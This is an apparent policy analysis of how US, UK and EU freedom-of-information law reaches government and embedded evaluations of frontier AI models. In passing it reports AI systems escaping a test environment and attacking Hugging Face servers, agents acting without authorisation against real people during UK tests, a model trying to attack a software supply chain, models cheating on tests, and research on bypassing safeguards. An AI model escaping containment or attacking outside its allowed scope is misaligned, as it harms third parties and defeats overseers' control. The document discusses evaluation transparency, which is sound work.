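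Hickok opposes the arrangement but explains that the tests are secret because an adversary who saw them could work out which attacks the government can and can't detect. She objects that nobody can obtain the criteria or the results through information requests. Anyone may send the NSA a FOIA request, but it would probably fail, and not only because the results are classified.

### A secrecy law with no harm test

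Under Section 6 of the National Security Agency Act of 1959, now 50 U.S.C. § 3605, no law requires disclosure of the NSA's organization or functions, or "of any information with respect to the activities thereof". Courts accept Section 6 as a secrecy statute under FOIA's Exemption 3.

Section 6 protects information whether or not it is classified. The NSA also does not have to predict harm from disclosure. The D.C. Circuit held in *Hayden v. NSA* (1979) that Congress had already decided that disclosing the agency's activities was potentially harmful. The foreseeable-harm rule of 2016 does not change this, because it does not apply to Exemption 3. The U.S. Department of Justice lists a law that gives similar protection to the functions of the Defense Intelligence Agency and two agencies that run or use spy satellites.

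The D.C. Circuit's *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. National Security Agency* (2012) shows how far Section 6 reaches. In January 2010 Google disclosed a cyberattack aimed mainly at the Gmail accounts of Chinese human rights activists, and newspapers reported that the company had contacted the NSA immediately afterwards. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) asked the NSA for any cybersecurity agreement with Google and for the agency's communications with the company about Gmail and encryption.

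The NSA gave a Glomar response. According to the district court's opinion in *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. National Security Agency*, the agency acknowledged working with "a broad range of commercial partners" but would not confirm or deny a relationship with Google.

EPIC argued that some of the records might be unsolicited messages from Google, which would reveal nothing about the NSA. The appeals court disagreed, holding that any relationship or communication between the NSA and a private company is an "activity" of the agency, no matter who started it. The NSA looks for security flaws in commercial products that the government uses. Confirming that it had records about Gmail might reveal whether it had investigated the attack or considered it a threat to government systems. The court added that companies might hesitate to contact the NSA if a FOIA request could expose the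 contact.

EPIC also wanted the NSA to search its files and separate out anything releasable before refusing the request. The court said this would be a pointless expense, because the only issue was whether admitting that records existed would reveal protected information. An agency that wins on a Glomar response therefore never has to produce a Vaughn index.

EPIC also could not rely on the story being widely known. A former NSA director had called cooperation with companies like Google "inevitable", but the court held that only an official acknowledgement could weaken the agency's claim.

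### What the Google case means for AI tests

The same reasoning would apply to a request for the NSA's tests of an AI model. Testing a model is an activity of the agency, so the NSA could probably refuse to say whether it had tested the model. An announcement of the testing by the model's developer would not count as an official acknowledgement.

The president's order officially reveals that the benchmarking process exists. But in *Wilner v. NSA* (2009), which the D.C. Circuit cited with approval, the Second Circuit held that the president's disclosure of an intelligence program did not oblige the NSA to reveal how it worked. A requester could probably make the NSA admit that it runs AI tests, which is already public knowledge, but get nothing further.

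Section 6 also lets the NSA avoid an argument that may help Protect Democracy in its lawsuit over the framework. If officials showed test results to company staff without security clearances, a requester could question whether the results were properly classified. The NSA could then stop claiming the results are classified and rely on Section 6 alone.

The protection has some limits. In *Founding Church of Scientology v. NSA* (1979), the D.C. Circuit rejected a vague affidavit and warned that a word as elastic as "activities" must be read in light of the dangers Congress had in mind. The NSA must explain which activity a disclosure would reveal and how. It did so successfully in the Google case.

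A requester could also ask for records from the other two agencies that share responsibility for the benchmarks. A Treasury memo about the department's own staffing or budget for the project does not obviously describe an NSA activity. But Section 6 also applies to documents outside the NSA's files, so the Treasury could still remove passages about the NSA's work.

The NSA could still choose to publish unclassified results, for example by announcing that a model had passed or failed without describing the tests.

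The NSA's testing may extend beyond these benchmarks. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a June 5 presidential memorandum directing the NSA and other bodies to work with industry on the security of data centers and advanced AI. That work could include joint testing, and the records would have the same protection.

### Which White House offices are agencies?

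In *Armstrong v. Executive Office of the President* (1996), the D.C. Circuit held that the National Security Council falls outside FOIA. The court considered how closely the council worked with the president, whether it had a structure of its own, and what authority the president had given it.

The council had an organised staff, but the president chairs it, and the court found that it had no substantial authority apart from advising and assisting him. The council had previously treated itself as an agency for some purposes, but the court did not consider this decisive. One judge dissented.

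The council's papers are presidential records. The public can start requesting them under FOIA five years after a president leaves office, and the president can restrict some categories for up to 12 years. The public therefore couldn't request a 2026 council memo about a dangerous model until 2034 at the earliest, and anything still classified would stay secret.

Congress created ONCD by statute, and Protect Democracy's complaint describes it as an office that coordinates and implements national cyber policy. ONCD has proposed its own FOIA regulations, which suggests it accepts that the law applies to it. *Armstrong* suggests that ONCD could later reverse that position, but it would then have to explain why an office with those duties only gives advice.

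It is less clear whether the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, is an agency under the Freedom of Information Act. The Director of National Intelligence chairs it, and other senior officials serve as vice chairs. In *Meyer v. Bush* (1993), the D.C. Circuit held that a task force on regulation, made up of the vice president and department heads, was not an agency, partly because it had no real structure apart from its members. The AI task force may be similar. A requester would do better to ask the members' own agencies for any task force records they hold.

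A pending Supreme Court case about the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), President Trump's cost-cutting office, could affect how requesters prove that an office is an agency. The government maintains that DOGE only advised, while the watchdog group CREW argues that it wielded real power over other agencies. A district judge allowed CREW to question officials and obtain documents. In 2025 the Supreme Court told the lower courts to narrow that inquiry and said that an office does not become an agency because others find its advice persuasive. Law360's *High Court To Consider DOGE FOIA Dispute* reports that the justices will now review the D.C. Circuit's decision to allow limited fact-finding.

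If the Court rules out such fact-finding, judges may have to rely mainly on an office's founding documents and the government's description of it. The White House could then give decisions about AI models to a group that formally only makes recommendations, and a requester would have little means of showing that the group actually made the decisions. A narrower ruling might deal only with the questions CREW may ask. Either way, the case should matter less for ONCD, whose duties are set out in a statute.

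### When a private body holds the records

The main precedent on private research is *Forsham v. Harris* (1980). A group of doctors used federal grants to compare treatments for diabetes and reported that a common drug might increase deaths from heart disease. Other doctors disputed the finding and asked the government for the raw data on about a thousand patients. The government had the right to take the data but had never done so. The Supreme Court held that the data were not agency records, even though regulators had relied on the study's conclusions.

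In *Department of Justice v. Tax Analysts* (1989), a publisher wanted copies of court decisions that the Justice Department had received in tax cases. The department objected that the courts had written them. The Supreme Court ruled for the publisher because the department had obtained the decisions through its official work and possessed them. The same reasoning would cover a private auditor's report that reached CAISI.

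Records held by government contractors fall between the two cases. Since 2007, FOIA has covered information that a contractor keeps for an agency "for the purposes of records management", which mostly means storage. The D.C. Circuit had already gone further in *Burka v. Department of Health and Human Services* (1996). It treated a contractor's data from a smoking survey as the department's because the department had ordered the research, supervised it closely and planned to take the data at the end. If CAISI hired a company to test a model on similar terms, the results would probably be agency records even while they were stored on the company's servers.

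Congress also softened *Forsham* in 1998. The public can use FOIA to get some data from federally funded research at universities, hospitals and non-profits, if the government used the published findings in an action with the force of law. The change is unlikely to help with AI testing, because the framework is officially voluntary and a developer's own audit has no federal funding.

#### A model that never leaves the developer's computers

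If government testers run tests on a developer's machines at its office and leave with a two-page summary, the summary is an agency record. So are the emails they sent to colleagues from government accounts. The thousands of pages of logs they left behind probably are not, because the agency never obtained them.

A requester could argue that the testers read the logs and based their conclusions on them. That would at least distinguish the case from *Judicial Watch v. Federal Housing Finance Agency* (2011), in which the D.C. Circuit held that Fannie Mae's and Freddie Mac's records of political donations were not agency records. The housing agency had taken legal control of the two mortgage companies, but nobody there had read or used those records.

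The terms of access could still defeat a request for the logs. Under section 3(b) of the president's order, developers provide "access" to their models subject to requirements on confidentiality, use and nondisclosure. A developer could use those requirements to keep control of the logs and limit what the testers did with them, and both would count in the developer's favor under the D.C. Circuit's four-part control test.

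If a tester types conclusions on a company laptop and leaves them there, the agency has created a document that it may no longer control. The Federal Records Act requires agencies to keep adequate records of their decisions, so officials should not leave the only explanation of an important decision with a developer. But members of the public can rarely sue to enforce that duty.

Security is a legitimate reason to leave the material with the developer. The Congressional Research Service warns that federal systems holding sensitive details about models could attract hackers. Testing on the developer's machines reduces that risk but puts most of the evidence beyond FOIA.

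#### An audit that the developer pays for

Private audits will soon be more common. On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). President Trump told reporters that the companies were "going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*).

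On December 3 the companies met the AI task force, and the White House published a set of deadlines that evening. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what each company agreed to do:

- form an internal team to monitor model safety by December 31
- hire an external auditor by December 31
- announce a timeline for technical safety controls by December 31
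- have minimum internal standards for those controls in place by January 31, 2027
- aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance by January 31, 2027

The commitments are voluntary, and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. None of the five commitments requires a company to publish the audit or send it to the government.

The case for applying FOIA to an unpublished audit of this kind would be weaker than it was for the diabetes data in *Forsham*. The developer would choose the auditor, pay for the work and receive the report. The government would not have funded the audit and would have no right to a copy under the listed commitments.

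If a developer did send the audit to the Commerce Department, FOIA would apply to that copy, though the department could rely on Exemption 4 to withhold it. A requester might learn more by asking the Office of Science and Technology Policy for records of the December meeting. Its director attended, and the office is subject to FOIA.

### What embedded evaluators may publish

Some outside evaluators now work inside AI companies, and their contracts determine what the public learns. In October, Anthropic gave six staff of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, access similar to an employee's. METR will publish the results of its risk assessments, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions but can require METR to remove certain sensitive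 information.

These removals can be extensive. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic had the right to redact any information that was not public. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

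METR had the right to reveal that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its own findings depended on the redacted material. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The table is rather like a voluntary Vaughn index, and gives readers more information than the NSA gave EPIC. But unlike FOIA requesters, who can ask a judge to review a deletion, readers of METR's report have no way to appeal a redaction.

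OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in November. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the four publish independently, but the company can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of work on the company's internal tests, with findings for both OpenAI and the public. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months. Apollo can publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, so it could tell readers if it had not seen something important.

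Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised outside researchers "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the program appeared much more restrictive than that. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of evaluators but agreed that the access fell short of the promise. Neither the promise nor the contracts give an outsider any right to the results.

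### Expertise and the right to ask

The best argument for private evaluators is how much they have already published. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. On August 26, OpenAI published a 37-page report on the incident. The non-profits METR and Redwood Research published their own analysis the same day, based on about 1,300 transcripts. According to Protect Democracy, they found that about 700 AI agents took part in the attack. A FOIA request would have been very unlikely to produce anything comparable in six weeks, and the transcripts probably weren't agency records.

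Evaluators inside a company can also find problems earlier. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo sells evaluation services, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the incident supports it.

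OpenAI invited METR and Redwood in, but a company can decline to invite anyone, or choose a less curious auditor next time. Although FOIA is slow and has many exemptions, it doesn't depend on the goodwill of the organisation being examined.

The NSA knows how real attacks work, has experience handling secrets, and can test with methods that no civilian laboratory should have. These advantages are enough to explain its role, and there is no public evidence that officials chose it to avoid FOIA. The effect on requesters is much the same as if they had, though, and it came just as officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing. The public was not in an especially strong position before that, either. The Congressional Research Service points out that NIST's first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency.

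The NSA could keep its methods secret and still disclose part of the process. Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* suggests that officials keep the attack tests classified but publish a simpler measure of computing power or ability, so that developers know whether their models face review. The government could also ask CAISI to write an unclassified summary of each classified test. A summary in CAISI's files would be an agency record, but Section 6 might still exempt any passage about the NSA's work from disclosure. The agencies would have to agree before testing began on what CAISI could publish. Developers and their auditors could also agree in advance on what can be published, and the companies that signed the September commitment have until December 31 to write such a term into their contracts.

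## The UK AI Security Institute and the Freedom of Information Act 2000

The UK AI Security Institute, which tests AI models, works with an intelligence agency, but it is part of an ordinary government department and publishes much of what it finds. Anyone can ask the department for the rest under the Freedom of Information Act 2000. To refuse, the department must usually satisfy the public interest test, which the US Freedom of Information Act does not impose on agencies.

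### Why the UK Act covers AISI

The UK Act applies to the public bodies listed in its first schedule, including government departments. AISI is a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), according to the institute's web page for *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). A request to AISI is therefore legally a request to DSIT.

Responsibility for AISI may be shifting within the government. In September 2026 the Cabinet Office announced the institute's new vice-chair in *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). In October the Cabinet Office and a Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade jointly issued *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), a speech by the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. A move would change where requests are sent but not the right to an answer,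 because the UK Act covers all of these departments.

A requester writes to the department and gives a name, but does not have to give a reason. The department has 20 working days to reply, and can take longer if it needs time to weigh the public interest. A dissatisfied requester can ask for an internal review and then complain to the Information Commissioner, the independent regulator. Either side can appeal the Commissioner's decision to the First-tier Tribunal, and from there to the Upper Tribunal on points of law, and neither needs a lawyer at any stage.

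A central government department can refuse a request if finding the information would take more than about 24 hours of staff time. This limit could be enough to block a request for every transcript AISI has ever made, but it should not block a request for the final report on one named model.

The UK Act also covers information that someone else holds on the department's behalf. If a contractor stores AISI's test logs, a requester can still ask DSIT for them. Requesters probably cannot obtain logs that a developer keeps for its own purposes on its own computers, as is also the case in the United States.

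Parliament can keep a research body outside the UK Act altogether. When it created the Advanced Research and Invention Agency in 2022 to fund ambitious and risky science, it left the agency off the list of bodies that must answer information requests. Ministers argued that requests would burden a small organisation that needed to move quickly. Opponents replied that an agency spending hundreds of millions of pounds on projects likely to fail needed more scrutiny than most.

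The agency also funds research on AI safety, so two publicly funded British bodies can work on similar problems while only one is subject to the Act. A requester can ask DSIT for what the agency has sent it, but cannot use the Act to get the agency's other records. AISI is not excluded, so ministers who want to withhold its records have to rely on the Act's exemptions.

### The exemptions that matter

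| Section of the UK Act | What it covers | Does the public interest test apply? |
|---|---|---|
| 23 | Information from or about the security bodies | No |
| 24 | Other information, if secrecy is required to safeguard national security | Yes |
| 35 | The making of government policy, and communications between ministers | Yes |
| 36 | Other information whose release would inhibit frank advice or harm the conduct of public affairs | Yes |
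| 41 | Information that someone gave the department in confidence | No, but the law of confidence has a public interest defence |
| 43 | Trade secrets, and information whose release would harm someone's commercial interests | Yes |

An exemption is "absolute" if the public interest test does not apply to it and "qualified" if it does. Under a qualified exemption, the department may withhold information only if the public interest in secrecy outweighs the public interest in disclosure. If the two are equal, it must release the information.

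Three other exemptions could matter in particular cases. Section 38 covers information that would endanger someone's health or safety, so an official could refuse to release instructions for making a nerve agent simply because they are dangerous. The US FOIA has no such exemption. Section 27 protects relations with other countries and could cover what CAISI tells AISI during a joint test. Section 22A covers unfinished research intended to lead to a published report, if early release would harm the research. All three are subject to the public interest test.

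#### Section 23 and joint work with GCHQ

GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, is outside the UK Act, so nobody can send it a request. Section 23 also exempts information held by other departments if one of the listed security bodies supplied it, directly or indirectly, or if it "relates to" one of them. The list includes GCHQ and the domestic and foreign intelligence services. A department using this exemption does not have to show that disclosure would do harm.

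Section 23 matters to AISI because the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises British organisations on cyberattacks, is part of GCHQ, one of the bodies the section lists. In a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025), then technology secretary, wrote that AISI builds on the NCSC's expertise. He also named the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory as a partner in judging whether models could help with dangerous science. The laboratory belongs to the Ministry of Defence and is not on the section 23 list, so its contributions are not automatically exempt. DSIT would have to justify withholding them under section 24 or another qualified exemption.

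If AISI designs a hacking test and an NCSC specialist sends back comments, those comments are exempt even if the specialist wrote only that the design looks sensible. If an AISI employee summarises the comments in a report, the summary is also exempt, because the NCSC supplied the information indirectly.

It is less clear whether section 23 covers the score that a model later gets on the test. AISI produced the score, which describes the model. DSIT could argue that the score still relates to GCHQ because GCHQ staff helped to shape the test, and tribunals have read "relates to" broadly. But in *Corderoy and Ahmed v Information Commissioner* (2017), about legal advice on a drone strike in Syria, the Upper Tribunal held that section 23 did not cover legal analysis that could be separated from information about the security bodies, although the government won under other exemptions. On that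 reasoning, section 23 should not cover a bare score but would cover an account of how NCSC staff expected an attacker to behave.

A department can also refuse to confirm or deny that it holds information about a security body, as a US agency does in a Glomar response. The Upper Tribunal held in 2021 that a department may cite sections 23 and 24 as alternatives without revealing which one applies, so that the refusal does not disclose GCHQ's involvement. The requester then does not know whether there is a public interest argument to make.

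#### Ministerial certificates

A minister can strengthen a claim to either exemption by signing a certificate. Under section 23, the certificate is conclusive evidence that the information came from or relates to a security body. Under section 24, it is conclusive evidence that secrecy is required to safeguard national security. A section 24 certificate can describe the information in general terms and cover information that does not yet exist, so a minister could in principle sign one certificate for a whole class of future AI tests.

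A requester or the Commissioner can appeal against a certificate. The tribunal can quash a section 23 certificate if the information does not fall within the section. It can quash a section 24 certificate only if the minister lacked reasonable grounds for signing it. Even when a section 24 certificate is valid, the public interest test still applies.

Section 53 separately allows cabinet ministers and the Attorney General to override an order to disclose information. The Attorney General used this power after a tribunal ordered the release of letters Prince Charles had written to ministers, but the Supreme Court quashed the override in 2015. A minister who used it to suppress an AI evaluation would therefore risk losing in court, and would draw a great deal of attention to the evaluation.

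#### Sections 41 and 43: what developers supply

Section 41 applies only to information that the department obtained from someone else, and only if releasing it would be a breach of confidence for which that person could successfully sue. A developer's unpublished safety report could qualify, but a score that AISI staff produced normally would not, because AISI did not obtain it from the developer.

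The agreements between AISI and developers are also hard to fit within section 41. In *Derry City Council v Information Commissioner* (2006), a tribunal considered a contract between Ryanair and a council that owned an airport. It held that terms agreed between two parties are not information that one obtained from the other, and the council had to disclose them. Technical details that a developer attached to an agreement might count as information obtained from the developer.

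The remaining exemption, section 43, is harder for a company to use than Exemption 4 in the United States. Unless the information is a trade secret, DSIT must show that disclosure would harm, or would be likely to harm, someone's commercial interests. The Commissioner expects evidence of this from the company, not just an official's guess. DSIT must then apply the public interest test. There would be a strong case for disclosing a clause that let a developer delay or edit AISI's findings, since it would affect how far the public could rely on everything AISI publishes about that company.

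#### Sections 35 and 36: policy and advice

Section 35 covers information about the making of government policy, whether or not its release would do harm. Once ministers have taken a decision, however, the section no longer covers statistics that informed it. A record that a model broke into a network in a given number of attempts looks like a statistic, so section 35 should not protect it after the decision. American courts disagreed about a similar question over the 1990 census, but Parliament wrote an answer into the UK Act.

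Section 36 covers information that section 35 does not. To rely on it, DSIT generally needs a minister's reasonable opinion that disclosure would inhibit frank advice or otherwise prejudice the effective conduct of public affairs. AISI could use this exemption to protect test questions it plans to reuse.

Ministers can also publish advice they might have been entitled to withhold. AISI wrote to the prime minister on November 29, 2026, and Downing Street put the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) on the government's website the next day.

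### How the Commissioner and the tribunal test a national security claim

Section 24 is likely to be DSIT's main ground for withholding dangerous findings that did not come from GCHQ. Unlike Exemption 1 in the United States, it does not depend on whether anyone has classified the document. Two recent decisions, neither of which concerns AI evaluations, show how the regulator and the tribunal examine such claims.

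#### A DSIT report on election disinformation

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) ruled on a refusal by DSIT itself in *Decision notice* IC-374825-D9K4 (2025). In January 2025 a requester asked for reports on the 2024 general election from DSIT's National Security Online Information Team, which watches for disinformation. The request covered one week of work by the team and its contractor, Crisp Thinking. The requester also asked how many times the team had referred possible rule breaches to social media companies in June 2024.

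DSIT had deleted all but one of the contractor's reports under its retention policy. It withheld the remaining report, citing section 24, and told the requester that it could not redact the report to make partial release safe. It also withheld the number of referrals.

The requester complained to the Commissioner in April 2025. In October, during the investigation, DSIT changed its mind on both points. It released the report with redactions and disclosed that the number was ten.

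The Commissioner then read the full report and ruled on the redactions that remained. Under the UK Act, secrecy must be "required" for national security, which the Commissioner takes to mean reasonably necessary. There must be a real possibility of harm, but the harm need not be direct or immediate. DSIT argued that releasing the redacted passages would show hostile states how it detects disinformation, and that social media companies might cooperate less if its assessments of their platforms became public. It gave some of its reasons in confidence, so the requester could not respond to them.

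In November the Commissioner upheld every remaining redaction. On the public interest, the Commissioner thought that the existence of DSIT and its disinformation team went some way towards reassuring the public. This was generous to DSIT, because the same could be said of almost any secret program. A better reason was that DSIT had by then released the rest of the report.

DSIT could similarly argue that releasing an AI evaluation might show attackers which abilities AISI can detect, and that developers might share less if they feared publicity. But the department has released a redacted copy of a document that it once said it could not safely redact. A requester who receives the same answer about an AISI report has good reason to complain to the Commissioner.

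#### A list of extremism reports

The First-tier Tribunal's *Edward Williams v Information Commissioner & Anor* (2026) shows how broad a national security claim can be. Williams had asked the Home Office for every report by its Extremism Analysis Unit, 216 in all, and a dated list of their titles. The Home Office refused to release anything, and the Commissioner agreed.

Williams represented himself at a video hearing in March 2026. He questioned the official in charge of the unit under oath, which FOIA plaintiffs in the United States seldom get to do. The tribunal also heard from the official in a closed session, asked questions on Williams's behalf, and read Williams a summary afterwards. The tribunal had the full list of titles and a sample of ten reports.

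Williams won on 26 titles, because the Home Office had already given them to him in 2019, but lost on everything else. The tribunal reasoned that a complete list would reveal what the unit had studied and what it had neglected, and that extremists could exploit the gaps. If the titles were exempt, the reports had to be exempt too, because any readable passage in a report would reveal its subject. Some reports were up to ten years old, but the tribunal accepted the official's evidence that old ideologies persist and that the reports' age did not remove the danger.

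The tribunal followed earlier rulings that it should reflect very carefully before overriding a department's sincere views on national security. Under those rulings, a requester will also probably need a "compelling" public interest to obtain disclosure, since even a small chance of serious harm can weigh heavily against it. The public interest test therefore helps requesters less in security cases than the wording of the UK Act might suggest.

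First-tier Tribunal decisions do not bind later tribunals, but the reasoning could easily apply to AISI. A complete, dated list of its tests might show an attacker which kinds of misuse it had not examined. AISI has a weaker case than the Home Office unit in one respect, because it has already published a research agenda and described many of its tests. The argument that a title reveals the subject is weak when AISI has already discussed that subject on its blog. A requester would do better to ask for one report on a model that AISI has already discussed than for the whole catalogue.

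### What AISI publishes by choice

AISI's blog goes back to February 2024 and covers much more than test scores. The institute has released its testing software, described how models cheat in its tests, and published research on an automated way to bypass the safeguards of the best-defended models. It also names American models, and kept doing so while CAISI's reports were paused.

In April 2026, for example, AISI published results for Anthropic's Mythos Preview on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a weakly defended company. AISI reported that the model finished the attack in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. It also gave the average for the next best model, and stated how many attempts each model had and how much text it could process, so that readers can judge whether the comparison was fair.

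Ministers rely on this work in public. In *Artificial intelligence update*, a September 2026 statement to Parliament, Narayan (2026) cited AISI's finding that the length of cyber tasks models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. Members of Parliament could look up and check the research.

#### The December 2026 report on two OpenAI models

On December 1, 2026, AISI published results from Zero Energy, a harder simulated network that it had spent five months building with the security company SpecterOps. The NCSC helped review the design. Unlike AISI's earlier networks, Zero Energy had no planted way in.

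The models had to take control of the Windows computers in the fictional company's research division. They began with access to the network but no passwords for it, and received no instructions beyond the objective. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that the models devised new techniques and built or repaired their own tools.

| Model | Result | Median time for a successful run | Median cost |
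|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Succeeded in all 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Succeeded in all 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every time | None | None |

Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the network to hold out much longer.

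AISI also disclosed that it had set up a router wrongly, which let the models disguise their connections as coming from inside the network and reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones. Some of the defences were therefore never properly tested, and the results probably make the models look somewhat better than they would have on the network AISI meant to build.

The institute listed other limits. Nobody was watching the network for intruders, and one of the main Windows protections was switched off because it did not work well in the simulation. The network was small and had none of the cloud services that most companies use. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) also warned that the developer's cyber safeguards had been disabled, so the results do not show what an ordinary user could do.

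A criminal can learn from these disclosures that the models are capable and roughly what an attack would cost if the safeguards failed. The disclosures are much more useful to a company deciding how quickly to improve its defences, as the NCSC urged organisations to do. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from November 10 to 13, before its release, and published its findings about two weeks after the launch.

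#### What AISI did not publish with it

The study's web page has a technical paper and a blog post, but not the transcripts of the runs, the files needed to rebuild the network, the NCSC's review or AISI's correspondence with OpenAI. A requester could ask for each of these, and DSIT's answers would probably differ from one to the next.

The transcripts would be the hardest to obtain, apart from anything that came from GCHQ. They presumably contain working attacks on Windows systems, some of which might work against real companies. Section 24 would probably apply, and the public interest in withholding such passages would be strong until the weaknesses were fixed. DSIT might also argue that removing the dangerous passages from hundreds of hours of logs would be an unreasonable burden. The tribunal in the extremism case heard a similar argument from the Home Office but did not need to decide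 it.

AISI could try to withhold the network's design under section 36 if it plans to use Zero Energy again. The NCSC's review would be exempt under section 23. Since AISI has already announced that the NCSC was involved, DSIT could hardly refuse to confirm that it holds information from the NCSC, but it would not have to release any of it.

The correspondence with OpenAI is more promising. Messages from AISI staff count as information DSIT obtained from the company only where they repeat what OpenAI supplied. The messages would show whether OpenAI saw a draft, what it asked AISI to change and whether AISI agreed. DSIT could claim section 36 for frank exchanges and section 43 for commercial details, but would have to weigh both against the public's interest in knowing whether the findings were independent.

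### Is AISI open, or only selective?

AISI's worst publicity of 2026 came from an incident that it disclosed itself. During the summer, while it was comparing two simulated networks using seven models and 122 runs, AI agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI published an account of the incident and a technical report. In October it published a description of new security measures and a study of why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had tried to attack a software supply chain, meaning code that other people's systems depend on. These disclosures show that AISI does not publish only what makes it look good, although it might have expected the victims to find out anyway.

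AISI has also published findings that are awkward for developers. In September it reported that GPT-6 Astra made unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. Together with the Zero Energy report, this is good evidence that an institute working closely with an intelligence agency can publish scores, costs, methods and mistakes from its tests of the most capable American models. Officials who claim that every stage of such testing must be secret have to account for what AISI has published.

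AISI may not publish everything it safely could. In July 2026 it compared new results on open models with "internal evaluations" it had carried out in 2025, which suggests that it sometimes reports a conclusion without the tests behind it. The Zero Energy results also supported OpenAI's view that both models had reached OpenAI's "Critical" level for cyber ability, so they did not show what AISI would do if it found a danger that the developer denied. AISI has depended on developers' cooperation to test unreleased models, and a company that disliked a report could offer less access next time. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes the institute as treading "a delicate path" as calls for regulation grow.

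The UK Act could help to establish how selectively AISI publishes its evaluations. A requester could ask how many evaluations the institute finished in a given year, how many it published, and how many concerned models that were not yet on sale. These numbers would reveal much less than titles would. The First-tier Tribunal printed the total of 216 extremism reports in its judgment while keeping their titles secret, and DSIT disclosed its own monthly figure after the Commissioner began asking questions.

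## The EU AI Office and the right of access to documents

The European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the EU's AI Act, can demand documents and access to a model, and the Commission can fine a company that refuses. AISI, by contrast, depends largely on developers' goodwill, so the AI Office may come to hold fuller records of AI testing than AISI or CAISI. The public's right to see these records comes from Regulation 1049/2001, which has governed access to the Commission's documents since December 2001.

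The regulation clearly covers the AI Office, because the AI Act treats the Office as a function of the Commission and any reference to the Office as a reference to the Commission. In the United States, by contrast, lawyers dispute whether freedom of information law covers some White House offices. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, gives the current wording.

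### Who may ask, and for what

Any EU citizen, and any person or company with a residence or registered office in a member state, may request documents, as the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2008) explains. The regulation also lets the institutions accept requests from other people. Applicants do not have to give a reason.

The Commission has 15 working days to answer after it registers a request, and can take 15 more in exceptional cases, such as requests for a very large number of documents. If it refuses or misses the deadline, the applicant can file a "confirmatory application", which asks the Commission to reconsider within the same time limits. After that, the applicant can sue in the EU's General Court or complain to the European Ombudsman. A complaint costs nothing, but the Ombudsman can only recommend disclosure.

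The right covers documents the Commission received as well as those it wrote, so it includes a developer's report once the Commission has a copy. It does not cover information that is not in a document. A British requester can ask how many evaluations AISI finished last year, but the same request to the AI Office would probably fail unless the number already appeared in a document or staff could extract it with a routine database search.

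According to a guide by the European Ombudsman, the Commission treats a document as covered by the access regulation only if someone has registered it. On this view, chat messages between testers, or raw logs that nobody filed, might fall outside the regulation. However, in 2025 the General Court ruled against the Commission over text messages between its president and the head of Pfizer, because the Commission had not credibly explained why it could not produce them.

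### When the Commission can refuse

| Exception in Regulation 1049/2001 | Can a public interest override it? |
|---|---|
| Article 4(1)(a): public security, defence, international relations | No |
| Article 4(2): commercial interests | Yes |
| Article 4(2): the purpose of inspections, investigations and audits | Yes |
| Article 4(3): the institution's decision-making, if disclosure would seriously undermine it | Yes |

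The Commission must refuse access to a document if disclosure would undermine public security, however much the public would gain from seeing it. The Commission does not have to classify the document first. This exception would clearly cover working attack code from a model's transcript. The exception for international relations works the same way, and would probably cover a test report that CAISI or AISI had sent to the Commission in confidence.

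Courts review these refusals lightly. In *Sison v Council* (2007), a man whom the Council of the EU had put on a terrorism list asked for the documents behind that decision. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, held that the Council had "a wide discretion" (quoted by the civil-liberties group Statewatch) to judge whether disclosure could harm the interests in Article 4(1)(a). A court mainly checks that the institution gave reasons, got its facts right and made no obvious error. The harm must still be reasonably foreseeable and not purely hypothetical.

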